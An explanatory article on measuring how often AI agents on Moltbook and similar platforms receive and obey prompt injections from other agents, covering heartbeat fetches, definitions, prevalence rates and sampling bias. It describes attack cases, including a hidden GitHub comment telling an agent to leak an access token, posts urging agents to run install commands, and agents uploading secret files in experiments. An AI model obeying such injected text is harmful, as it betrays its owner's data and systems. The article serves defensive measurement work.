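# Measuring prompt injection between AI agents on deployed platforms

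## What is agent-to-agent prompt injection, and where does it happen?

Prompt injection is an attack on programs that use a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting how the text it is given continues. The attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email that a user asks it to summarise. If the attack works, the model follows the instruction instead of doing its job, or does both. With a chatbot, the result may be no worse than a bad answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it post, fetch web pages, make payments or run code, and an attacker whose instruction it follows can make it do any of those things.

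Since January 2026, agents have also had their own social networks, where they read and answer each other's posts. The attack takes a new form there, called agent-to-agent prompt injection, in which one agent's account posts the instruction and another agent reads it. Researchers have published widely different figures for how common this is, even on the same site. Knowing how text passes from one agent to another, and which steps an outsider can observe, helps explain why.

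### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists what an agent's sequence contains: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the output of each tool call, which the software appends as text. A web page that the agent has just fetched is therefore in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

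The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this fix doesn't carry over to prompt injection, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for commands. He thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection mostly has.

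Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers that show, for example, where the user's turn or tool output begins. AI companies train models to rank a developer's text above a user's, and both above anything fetched from outside. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how well a model's internal activity reflects these labels. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning.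 The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers.

The style of the passages mattered far more than the label. On this account, a model can give a command in a web page the user's authority simply because it reads like something a user would write. The gardening conversation is one case study on one model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they placed user-like text inside tool output.

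*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without some enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out protection from a different architecture, or from ordinary software around the model that blocks certain actions whatever the model writes. It also does not show how often injections succeed, since a model that cannot resist every possible injection might still resist nearly all of those it meets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions and data as an open research problem, including how to define it precisely.

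### Direct, indirect and agent-to-agent injection

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model themselves. For example, a user tells a French translation bot to write a limerick instead of translating, and the bot writes one.

In indirect injection, the attacker never interacts directly with the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing unusual.

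Agent-to-agent injection is indirect injection sent from an agent's account. For example, a forum post about houseplants might end by asking every agent reading it to reply with the name of a fish. If an agent replies "haddock", the injection has worked. Because owners can dictate posts to their agents, the definition depends on which account publishes the post, not on who composed it. This case differs from the CV because the reader also writes. Other agents on the forum will read its reply, and Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, argues that a single injection could therefore spread through a network of agents. Naming a fish is harmless, but a request to install something or send a file could spread the same way.

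### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Most of the evidence comes from one pair of projects. One is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger built. It runs permanently on its owner's machine, takes messages through chat apps, and can use files, a command line and online accounts if the owner permits. Its first name was Clawdbot. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw three days later.

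Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January, between the two renamings, which explains the name. It is a separate project, a forum modelled on Reddit where only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote while people watch. Its communities are called submolts. Schlicht said that his own OpenClaw agent had written the site's code. By its own count, Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded posts from only 175,886 agents up to mid-April. Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

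A skill connects the two. It is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) described the procedure two days after Moltbook's launch. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file, downloads the rest of the skill, registers an account and sends back a link that the owner uses to claim it. One instruction in the file is to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a scheduled task that makes the agent fetch and read a platform at intervals without being asked.

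### One turn of the heartbeat

While the owner of an agent that joined in this way is asleep, OpenClaw still sends the model a prompt on a timer, by default every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the prompt is an instruction to read the checklist file HEARTBEAT.md and "follow it strictly". It arrives as a user message, although no user has typed anything.

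Under the checklist's Moltbook entry, if enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent must fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. The interval was four hours at launch. It changed to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). The agent is already obeying a stranger's text, but this is by design, because the owner has agreed to take instructions from the site. Willison worried at the time about what would happen if someone took over the site.

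The agent then reads the forum through Moltbook's API, a set of web addresses at which software can read and write without a browser. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a version of the file that has the agent request the 15 newest posts from its own feed, the 15 newest from the whole site and the top ten in the "hot" ranking. The server returns titles and bodies, and text from other accounts enters the model's sequence when OpenClaw appends them as tool output. If the houseplant post is among the fetched posts, the line about the fish is now in the same sequence as the owner's instructions, a few thousand tokens away and in the same plain English.

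The model may continue the sequence with an upvote, a comment, or a request to open a link in a post. Zenity Labs tried to induce that last action with its own posts. The model may also call a tool unrelated to Moltbook. If nothing needs the owner's attention, the agent replies with a fixed code word and OpenClaw discards the reply, so the owner sees no message.

What the agent reads on a visit may stay with it afterwards, however. By default the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation, so posts that the agent read at night can still be in its context when the owner asks for something the next day. OpenClaw has a setting that gives each heartbeat a fresh session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed on a private replica of Moltbook that such material can also pass into the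 agent's long-term notes. The test posts carried false information and no commands, so this was not prompt injection, but an injected command can get in the same way. The security company Irregular points out in *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* that the agent can also edit its own checklist, and a line that it copies there from a post becomes a standing instruction.

Whether an agent sees a given post depends heavily on these mechanics. When Zenity Labs looked, spam was pushing ordinary posts out of the 15 newest in less than a minute, while some posts had stayed at the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days and agents fetched them repeatedly. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote heartbeat.md to make replying to activity on the agent's own posts the first priority. After that, commenting on an agent's post was probably a surer way to reach it than publishing a new one. Owners can also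 change the routine. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook with a seven-step checklist every 20 minutes, and each agent made about 400 visits in a week.

### Who writes, who reads and what an observer can see

Anyone who registers an account on Moltbook can post there, and registration takes one API call, followed by a check of the owner's email address and a post on X. Other agents and human spectators read the posts. Similar sites appeared within weeks, and Zhang and colleagues list Clawk as the agents' version of X and 4claw as their version of 4chan. An outside observer can copy Moltbook's public posts and comments through the same API that the agents use. Gautam and colleagues do this with a program that requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes, and it falls behind when agents write more than 50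 posts in that time. The tables in their archive don't record which agent fetched which post, and they could not show what an agent did afterwards on its owner's machine.

The open web has many more kinds of author. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, sort them into site operators, people who supply content to someone else's site (a job advertisement, say), and users who leave comments. The readers are browsing agents, search assistants, crawlers and people, though people may not see an instruction in a page's hidden code. A researcher's crawler sees that code, but it can miss servers that no page links to, and a site can use cloaking, which means showing the crawler different content from what the intended victim sees. Web pages are seldom published from an agent's account, so injections there are mostly indirect but not agent-to-agent. They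 are still a useful comparison because the reading agent has the same weakness.

Agents get new abilities from registries such as ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share thousands of skills. Tool servers offer agents functions such as searching a calendar, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the description of each function goes into the model's input. Developers write these texts, and every agent that installs the skill or connects to the server reads them. A skill consists of instructions that the owner wants the agent to follow, so the agent is more likely to obey a hostile line there than one in a forum post. Observers can download a published skill and inspect all of it, including scripts, but the download may not contain every instruction the agent will receive. Moltbook's own skill tells the agent to fetch fresh instructions from the server at every visit.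 Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes in about five weeks.

### The words for counting

The prevalence of injection is the share of a stated population that contains one. If agents publish 10,000 posts on a forum in a week and 100 of them contain an injection (these numbers are invented), the prevalence is 1% of posts. It would be different for accounts, or for posts weighted by how many agents read them, so a prevalence figure means little until its population is clear.

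No researcher reads all 10,000 posts, so software flags the suspicious ones. If it flags 150 posts and 60 of them are injections, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are real injections, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Its recall, the share of real injections that it catches, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Counting every flagged post as an injection would give a rate of 1.5% instead of the true 1%, even though the software missed 40 injections.

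Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. The review improves precision but not recall, because reviewers never see injections that use none of the searched phrases.

The sampling frame is the list or feed from which the researcher draws the items to study. Khodayari and colleagues' frame for estimating prevalence was about half of the pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected in one month. On the imaginary forum, a frame limited to the "hot" list would leave out nearly all of the 10,000 posts, and careful labelling could not correct for the omission.

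Much of the literature on prompt injection reports the attack-success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page, and the researchers counted how often it uploaded the file. The researchers had put an injection in every page, so the result measures how dangerous such a page is to such an agent, but not how many such pages exist.

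The number of agents that strangers hijack is the product of how many items agents read, what share of those items contains an injection, and how often an agent that reads an injection obeys it. Laboratory tests estimate only the last of these, and only for the attacks and models that the experimenters chose, while outsiders usually do not know which models the agents on Moltbook run. Even a success rate of one half in trials leads to no hijackings if nobody posts the injection. An injection that succeeds once in a thousand readings can still hijack agents every day if it is at the top of a feed that thousands of agents fetch every half hour.

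## What exactly should be counted?

People who ask how common prompt injection is on a platform may want to know how many injections accounts post there, how often agents read them, how often agents that read them obey, or how much harm results. A count of hijacked agents doesn't measure harm, because one agent that obeys an injection may only post a harmless word, while another may send its owner's passwords to a stranger.

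### From attempt to harm

An attempt is an item that contains an injection, whether or not any agent reads it. Each occasion on which an agent reads an attempt is an exposure. Compliance means that an exposed agent does what the injected text says, and harm is what the owner or anyone else loses as a result. Over a fixed period, such as a week:

expected harm = attempts × exposures per attempt × compliance rate × harm per compliance

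Suppose accounts publish 100 injections in a week, agents read each one 50 times, one reading in 1,000 leads to compliance, and each compliance costs $200. The week would then have 5,000 exposures, five compliances and $1,000 of harm.

The compliance rate here is an average over exposures, and using an average over attempts instead can give a badly wrong count of hijackings. Suppose a feed contains two injections. Agents read one of them 10,000 times and never obey it, and they read the other ten times and obey it five times. The two success rates, 0% and 50%, average 25%. Multiplying that average by the 10,010 exposures gives an estimate of about 2,500 hijackings, when only five occurred. Multiplying a count of exposures by a success rate from a laboratory test that gave every attack equal weight risks the same error.

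Different parties hold the data for each term. Outsiders can count attempts in public posts and comments, but not in private messages. The security company Wiz could see private messages only because Moltbook had left its database unprotected, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* mentions 4,060 private conversations between agents. Measuring exposures requires a log of which agent fetched which post. Moltbook's owner could keep such a log because the site's servers answer every fetch, but outsiders see only the votes and comments that some readers leave.

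The agent complies on its owner's machine. The owner may have a record of the agent's tool calls, and so may the model's provider, if it hosts the model. The attacker learns of the compliance when the agent contacts a server the attacker controls. Harm may show up only in a bank statement or an email account, and the victim may never connect it with a forum post.

### One feed, several rates

Even for attempts alone, the rate depends on whether the unit is a post, an account or a reading. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, one spammer has posted the same injection 200 times, and 400 other accounts have each made two harmless posts. Agents have read the feed's posts 100,000 times in total. If the spam ranks low, each copy might be read five times. If one copy instead reaches the top of the "hot" list, it might be read 40,000 times, while the other 199 are still read five times each.

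| Unit | With the injection | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Accounts | 1 | 401 | 0.25% |
| Readings, if the ranking buries the spam | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Readings, if one copy tops the "hot" list | 40,995 | 100,000 | 41% |

All of these rates are correct. A moderator deleting the spam needs the post rate, and someone asking how many participants are hostile needs the account rate. Only the readings show what agents encounter. A developer writing a filter might care most about templates (wordings that attackers reuse with small changes), and this feed has only one.

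A few accounts can dominate real feeds too. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest account on Moltbook published 6,384 posts in 15 days. Ten authors wrote 20.5% of the posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32% of those collected up to 5 February, and almost all of the ones with usable timestamps came from that day. Those 131,399 comments are only 3.4% of the 3.86 million that Li reports for the site's first fortnight. A rate can therefore depend heavily on whether the study period includes one busy day.

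Bursts also make the post rate differ from the view rate. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, recorded spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. If such a burst lasted one minute on a day with another 43,000 posts, roughly the volume Li reports for 31 January, spam would make up about 10% of the day's posts. An agent that reads only the 15 newest posts would see the spam only if it visited during that minute or in the roughly half a minute that ordinary posts take to refill the list. If visits were spread evenly over the day, about 0.1% of them would encounter the spam.

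Comments should be counted separately from posts, because an agent that checks replies to its posts will read those replies regardless of the post's rank. For the web, Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting hosts when a site's operator wrote the injection, since a single setting can put it on thousands of pages. They find page counts more useful when outside contributors wrote the injection, because a different person may have added it to each page. In their data, one wording appeared on 1,018 hosts, and another appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts.

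Counting templates removes most of the repetition, but two different wordings can still use the same trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to resist successful attacks from two automated tools. Training on 7,132 attacks from one tool protected the model less well than training on 4,282 from the other. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model on 19 of 40 test tasks after training on the larger set, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The test was small, but the researchers think such tools keep rewording a few tricks, so a bigger collection may just contain more copies of the same techniques.

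### Counting views instead of posts

Large social platforms have a similar problem measuring harmful posts. Facebook (2019) defines prevalence as the share of all views that were views of harmful content. It draws a random sample of views and labels the content in each one, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

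YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking the site's rules. It leaves out spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. In a review that Google commissioned, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) called the method "thoroughly sensible". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

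For agents, a view is an exposure, so the view rate multiplied by the total number of readings gives the number of exposures in the chain. The share of posts that contain injections gives that number only if agents read every post equally often. The view rate can also be used to estimate the chance of exposure per visit. If 1% of readings are of an injection and an agent reads 40 posts per visit, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that readings are independent. In practice an agent may see the same popular post visit after visit, which concentrates the exposures in fewer visits.

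Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view when an item appears on a person's feed, even if the person scrolls past it. For an agent, the natural equivalent is that the item enters the model's input. Page views by human spectators and downloads by researchers' crawlers wouldn't count, although a crawler that uses Moltbook's API could look much like an agent in the server's log.

View rates also have weaknesses. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports researchers' criticism that prevalence can hide how much violating content there is, since a tiny share of an enormous number of views is still a lot. The rate also depends on how reviewers label the sample. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views because the company had changed its reviewers' training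 and workflow. Reviewers of prompt injections would need a rule for deciding what counts as one.

### The edges of the category

Some cases are easy to classify. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, studied GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. One bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool contained a comment that was hidden on the website but visible to an agent reading the raw text. The comment was addressed to the agent that checks for duplicate reports. It contained a notice of a fictitious "maintenance verification mode" and an instruction to copy an access token somewhere it could leak.

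Other texts contain the words of an attack without being one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) pairs a user's direct command to output the word "BLUE" with a request to summarise a web page that contains nearly the same command. In the second case, the command is only material to summarise. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases and, after some automatic filtering, reviewed the 123 remaining matches by hand. They rejected 116, including 53 coincidences of ordinary English and 29 security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. Similarly, Google ran a simple search of a public web archive and found mostly educational material. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a simple classifier also wrongly flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents from a test set made up of security writing.

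Khodayari and colleagues ask whether the text functions as an instruction to a model or is only description, quotation or explanation. A coder can make this more concrete by asking whether the text would still serve its purpose if no agent obeyed it, as a security report would but the hidden comment on GitHub would not. Quoted attacks should still get a separate label, because an agent may obey one by mistake, and an attacker can disguise a real instruction as an example.

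Spam and scams are harder to separate from injection. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent posted in a popular community and received three replies almost at once. One invited the reader to join a church by running an installation command. Another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet to win a bet, and the last promoted a marketplace and suggested a command for exploring it. All three tried to get the agent to use its tools, but they did so by making offers similar to ones that work on people. The hidden comment on GitHub made no offer and relied on the agent accepting a false claim of authority.

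This difference matters because agents on a technical forum often recommend software to each other, and a rule that counted every suggested command would count ordinary help. But an agent that installs malware because of a false promise is no safer than one that obeys a fake system message. It makes sense to count such solicitations too, but separately from injections. A general measure of harm cannot replace these counts. For example, 10a Labs classed 18.28% of Moltbook posts as harmful, but that figure includes insults and scams.

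Site owners also write instructions for other people's agents to protect their content. Google found pages that tell AI agents not to crawl them, and one meant to lure agents to a page of endless text. Khodayari and colleagues count such defensive text as injection and record its purpose. Nakibly and Babo reserve the word "attack" for text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. By this definition, only 43 of the 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI that they found in GitHub bug reports, proposed code changes and comments were attacks. Another 345 were defensive, and 374 steered what agents wrote, such as the language or tone of a review. The remaining two thirds were mostly messages that projects had left for their own agents.

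Messages that owners send to their own agents are not injections, since the owners want them obeyed, although Nakibly and Babo warn that anyone who can comment could forge such messages. A count of injection attempts should include defensive text, because its author wants to redirect an agent that works for someone else, and the mechanism is the same whether the motive is theft or privacy. The count should also record each attempt's purpose so that readers can calculate a separate rate for hostile text.

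Researchers also plant canaries, which are harmless injected instructions that reveal to the researcher when an agent has followed them. Zenity Labs did this with its own posts on Moltbook, and Tenable's researcher posted a command to see whether agents would run it and reported "minimal success". Canaries should count as injection attempts because agents that read them have been exposed, but they would inflate an estimate of criminal activity. Researchers could solve this by publishing lists of their test posts after their experiments.

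### Does it matter whether a person wrote the post?

An injection rate per account is not a rate per attacker, because one person can control any number of accounts. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. A person could post as an agent with a simple web request, and the site had no way to check whether an AI was running an account. Until Moltbook fixed the database, anyone could also edit other accounts' posts.

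Li tried to estimate how much of the activity people were directing. OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a timer, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompting would make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, which is zero when the gaps are all equal. The data covered 55,932 accounts over 14 days, and 9,838 of those accounts had posted at least five times. Of these 9,838, Li interpreted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

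These percentages exclude the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. The human-influenced group is just under 10% of all accounts. The results also varied greatly with the method. In a version dated five days earlier, Li used a shorter period and a minimum of three posts, and classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, irregular posting was associated with other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional content and owners with no followers on X. In the later version, neither content nor ownership was significantly related to posting rhythm.

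The coefficient of variation can also make an agent that nobody prompts look human-influenced. An agent that visits at regular intervals need not post every time. If it posts on each visit with a fixed probability p, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. Interruptions can distort the score even more. Moltbook was offline from 31 January to 3 February, about 68 hours by the start and end times that Li gives, though the paper calls it a 44-hour shutdown. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9 and look strongly human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the outage.

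Li relies on the outage as the main check on the method, because owners had to renew their agents' credentials afterwards. But Li reports the result inconsistently, stating in one place that human-operated accounts returned first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. Li also didn't know in advance who controlled any of the accounts. The study gives good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents were all acting alone, but it doesn't establish what share of them people were directing.

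GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* examined who wrote the text. The company ran its own AI-text detector on posts from a single crawl and classified 117 of the 134 as AI-written, eight as human and seven as mixed. The eight posts classified as human drew about 42% of the comments. Even with a perfect detector and a random sample, eight in 134 would be compatible with a true human share of roughly 3% to 11%. GPTZero's low figure for human writing doesn't contradict Li's high figure for human influence, because an owner can tell an agent what to post and let the model write it.

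10a Labs argues that its findings do not depend on whether an autonomous agent or a person using an agent's account delivers an attack, since the consequences are the same. This is right for exposure and compliance, because the reading agent's model receives the same tokens in either case. Authorship matters more for predicting how the number of attempts will change. If people write every injection, the number depends on how many attackers there are and how fast their scripts post. If hijacked agents republish injections, the number can grow without any more work by the attacker, and suspending the original account won't stop it. A coder can therefore classify each injection by the account that published it and record who wrote the text separately, often as "unknown".

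### A working definition

A coder who sees one item at a time, and can't know its author's motives for certain, could apply this rule:

An item is an agent-to-agent injection attempt if an agent's account published or sent it, and it directs agents that read it to take a specific action that isn't part of reading, discussing or rating it. This definition excludes text that the author only quotes or describes, offers that the reader could weigh and decline, and instructions from a source that the reader's owner has agreed to obey.

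Text that falsely claims to come from the platform, the developer or the owner counts as a direction, even if it is polite. The houseplant post from earlier is an attempt, because naming a fish has nothing to do with houseplants and the post gives no reason to name one. A post that asks "what do you think?" or requests an upvote is not an attempt. Moltbook's own heartbeat file does not count as an attempt, because owners sign their agents up to follow it, but a post that imitates the file does.

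For each item, the coder also records the account, the template and the apparent purpose (hostile, defensive, test, prank or unclear). The coder marks solicitations and quoted attacks so that researchers can add them to a broader count. The invitation to join a church by running a command is a solicitation. It would be an injection if the same post told every agent that Moltbook required the command.

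## How can posts and pages be sampled fairly?

Two researchers who agree on what an injection is can still report different rates if they look at different posts. Nobody has a complete list of web pages, and outsiders have no complete list of what agents read, so every study samples from whatever list is available. Web security researchers have had this problem for nearly twenty years, and several have measured how much the choice of list changes the results.

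### Where the lists come from

A crawl archive is a stored copy of pages that a program collected, mostly by following links. Common Crawl also finds pages through sitemaps and news feeds. To find some of the unlinked servers it misses, Khodayari and colleagues searched Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet by contacting numerical addresses directly. They found 285 hosts with injections in Common Crawl and another 1,757 through the scans. The scans can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched an attack phrase and so had no count of the clean ones. A survey of a registry of agents' tool servers will likewise miss any server that its developer never listed there.

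Researchers who study the sites people visit usually start from a ranking. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *Tranco*, compared four popular rankings and found 133 studies at leading venues that had relied on them. The four lists contained about 2.82 million sites in total, but only about 70,000 appeared on all four. About half of the top million sites on the best-known list, Alexa's, changed every day, because Alexa had switched, without announcing it, to ranking sites on a single day's traffic. The lists were also easy to manipulate. One web request was enough to put a site into Alexa's top million. Le Pochat and colleagues built a replacement, Tranco, that changes by about 0.6% a day and takes at least four times the effort to manipulate.

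Moltbook's "hot" list is also a ranking. A researcher who samples from it gets posts that agents are likely to read, but an attacker with enough accounts could vote a post onto it. Some posts also stayed at the top for more than 17 days, so two samples taken a week apart could contain many of the same posts.

The rankings mostly rely on telemetry, usage data that software or network services record about their users. Alexa claimed a panel of millions of people using many browser extensions, but Le Pochat and colleagues found only one extension that reported traffic. It ran on desktop Chrome and Firefox and had perhaps a million users at most. Cisco's Umbrella list counted domain name lookups, which cover more kinds of software but also include typing errors such as "google.conm". Only 49% of the list's entries returned a normal page.

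Telemetry comes closest to recording what users encounter, but only for the users it covers. Likewise, a security company's injection counts cover only its customers' agents. Businesses that pay for protection may attract more attacks than hobbyists do, or they may keep their agents away from risky sites, and the company's figures alone can't show which.

### One set of infected pages, four rates

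In *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2008) measured drive-by downloads, which install malware when someone merely visits a page. Their software scored billions of pages from Google's collection for suspicious features, such as deliberately unreadable scripts, and passed on about a million a day. A second system opened each page in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer on a virtual machine. It spent about two minutes monitoring for new processes and changed files, and ran antivirus software on whatever the page had sent. The researchers obtained several different rates with this system between January and October 2007.

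| Sample | Share malicious |
|---|---|
| URLs sent for full checking, most of them already suspicious | 5.1% |
| Random URLs, depending on topic | about 0.02% to 0.24% |
| The million URLs that appeared most often in Google's results | about 0.6% |
| Search queries with at least one malicious result | about 1.3% |

The 5.1% depends mainly on how strict the filter was, since a looser one would have sent more clean pages for checking. The random sample comes closest to measuring prevalence among pages, but it weights an unvisited page the same as a popular one. The 0.6% includes any site that was malicious at some point in the ten months, so the share at any one moment was probably lower.

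The rate for search queries comes closest to what users encountered, but it counts whole pages of results, not individual links. If every page had ten links and each affected page had one malicious link, a rate of 1.3% of queries would correspond to 0.13% of links. The same conversion, between visits and posts, matters for an agent that reads 40 posts per visit.

Weighting sites by popularity can greatly change a result. Only 2% of the malicious sites that Provos and colleagues found delivered their malware through adverts. Weighting sites by how often they appeared in search results raised the share to 12%, because advertisers favour popular sites. An advertising network can also put the same advert on thousands of sites almost at once and remove it just as fast. These attacks therefore came in short spikes, and a crawl in a quiet week would have missed most of them.

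### Different crawlers, different webs

Even with a fixed list of sites, the program that fetches them affects the result. Ahmad, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Apophanies or Epiphanies?*, sent eight crawling tools to the same 900 or so popular domains at almost the same moment, from internet addresses with similar reputations. The share of pages that loaded successfully ranged from 77% to 93%. The simplest tools download a page without running its scripts, so they missed much of the content that scripts load, including many trackers. Websites didn't block these simple tools more often than tools that drive a full browser. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that many bot detectors work only if the visitor runs scripts.

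Some agents receive a page's raw code, and others receive only the text that a browser would display. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their injections in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. A crawler that saved only the visible text would miss those injections, and so would an agent that reads only that text. The crawler should therefore collect pages in the same form as the agents under study receive them.

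Two collections of Moltbook posts differ more than tenfold in size. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) tried to collect all posts from 28 January to 8 February through the API, and obtained 20,040. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) covers 27 January to 7 February and contains 232,000 posts. Its crawler paged through the site's top, new and most-discussed feeds until they ran out, then fetched each post's own page. The two periods share eleven of their twelve days, so dates cannot explain the gap.

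Price and colleagues warn that the API may have missed posts made during busy periods and posts that were quickly deleted. Their collection is useful for studying the posts it contains, but it is not a random sample. An injection rate calculated from it could be higher or lower than the rate for the whole site, and there would be no way to tell which from the data.

### Pages that hide from crawlers

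Unlike a failed download, cloaking leaves no error, because the crawler receives a normal-looking page and records it as clean. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers, at prices from $167 to $13,188. The programs decide what to send by checking details such as the visitor's internet address, the browser name it reports, and whether it runs scripts. One came with a list of more than 50 million addresses to turn away, including those of security companies, hosting providers and universities such as MIT. Researchers who crawl from their own campus may therefore miss malicious pages that other visitors see.

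To get round this, Invernizzi and colleagues fetched each page as 11 different visitors, ranging from a simple robot to emulated phones and desktop browsers on home and mobile networks. They trained a classifier to tell malicious differences between the versions from ordinary ones, such as a layout for small screens. The classifier was right for 95.5% of labelled pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate ones. They then applied it to searches that attract fraud, such as those for luxury goods and weight-loss products. For these searches, 11.7% of the top 100 results and 4.9% of the adverts cloaked against Google's crawler.

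Those figures are for high-risk searches, not the web in general. Earlier studies that Invernizzi and colleagues review found cloaking in 2.2% of results for trending searches and 61% of results for searches like "viagra 50mg canada", so the choice of search terms can affect the measured rate more than any other part of the method.

A website could use the same checks to send an injection only to AI agents, which often give their software's name or connect from a known company's addresses. A study based on a general crawl archive would then count the page as clean. Researchers can detect this by fetching the page as an ordinary browser, as a known crawler and as an agent, and comparing the results.

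Moltbook's server sends out the text of each post, so the author can't show different versions to different readers. The author can still link to an outside page that changes depending on who visits, or to one that stays harmless until researchers have checked it. The server could also send different posts or instructions to different accounts, which a researcher can test for by requesting the same items from several accounts.

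### What the Observatory's collector could catch

The collector behind the Moltbook Observatory Archive can record at most 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421 posts, which Gautam and colleagues take as a sign that coverage was nearly complete.

20,421 posts a day averages only 28 per request, but posts don't arrive evenly. 10a Labs observed a spam campaign that published 5,000 posts in a minute, and the next request after a burst like that would miss nearly all of them. The collector can therefore lose a burst even when the day's total is well below the limit, and an attacker's copied posts are most likely to appear in a burst.

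On 9 February, agents published 371,085 posts, or about 515 every two minutes. Gautam and colleagues estimate that they captured fewer than 10% of that day's posts, which is consistent with capturing 50 of every 515. At that rate, the archive would have about 36,000 of the day's posts and lack about 335,000. The software published with the archive flags 9,247 of its 2,615,098 posts, or 0.35%, as injections. Even if every flag is correct, the injection rate for the whole period depends on what the missing posts contained.

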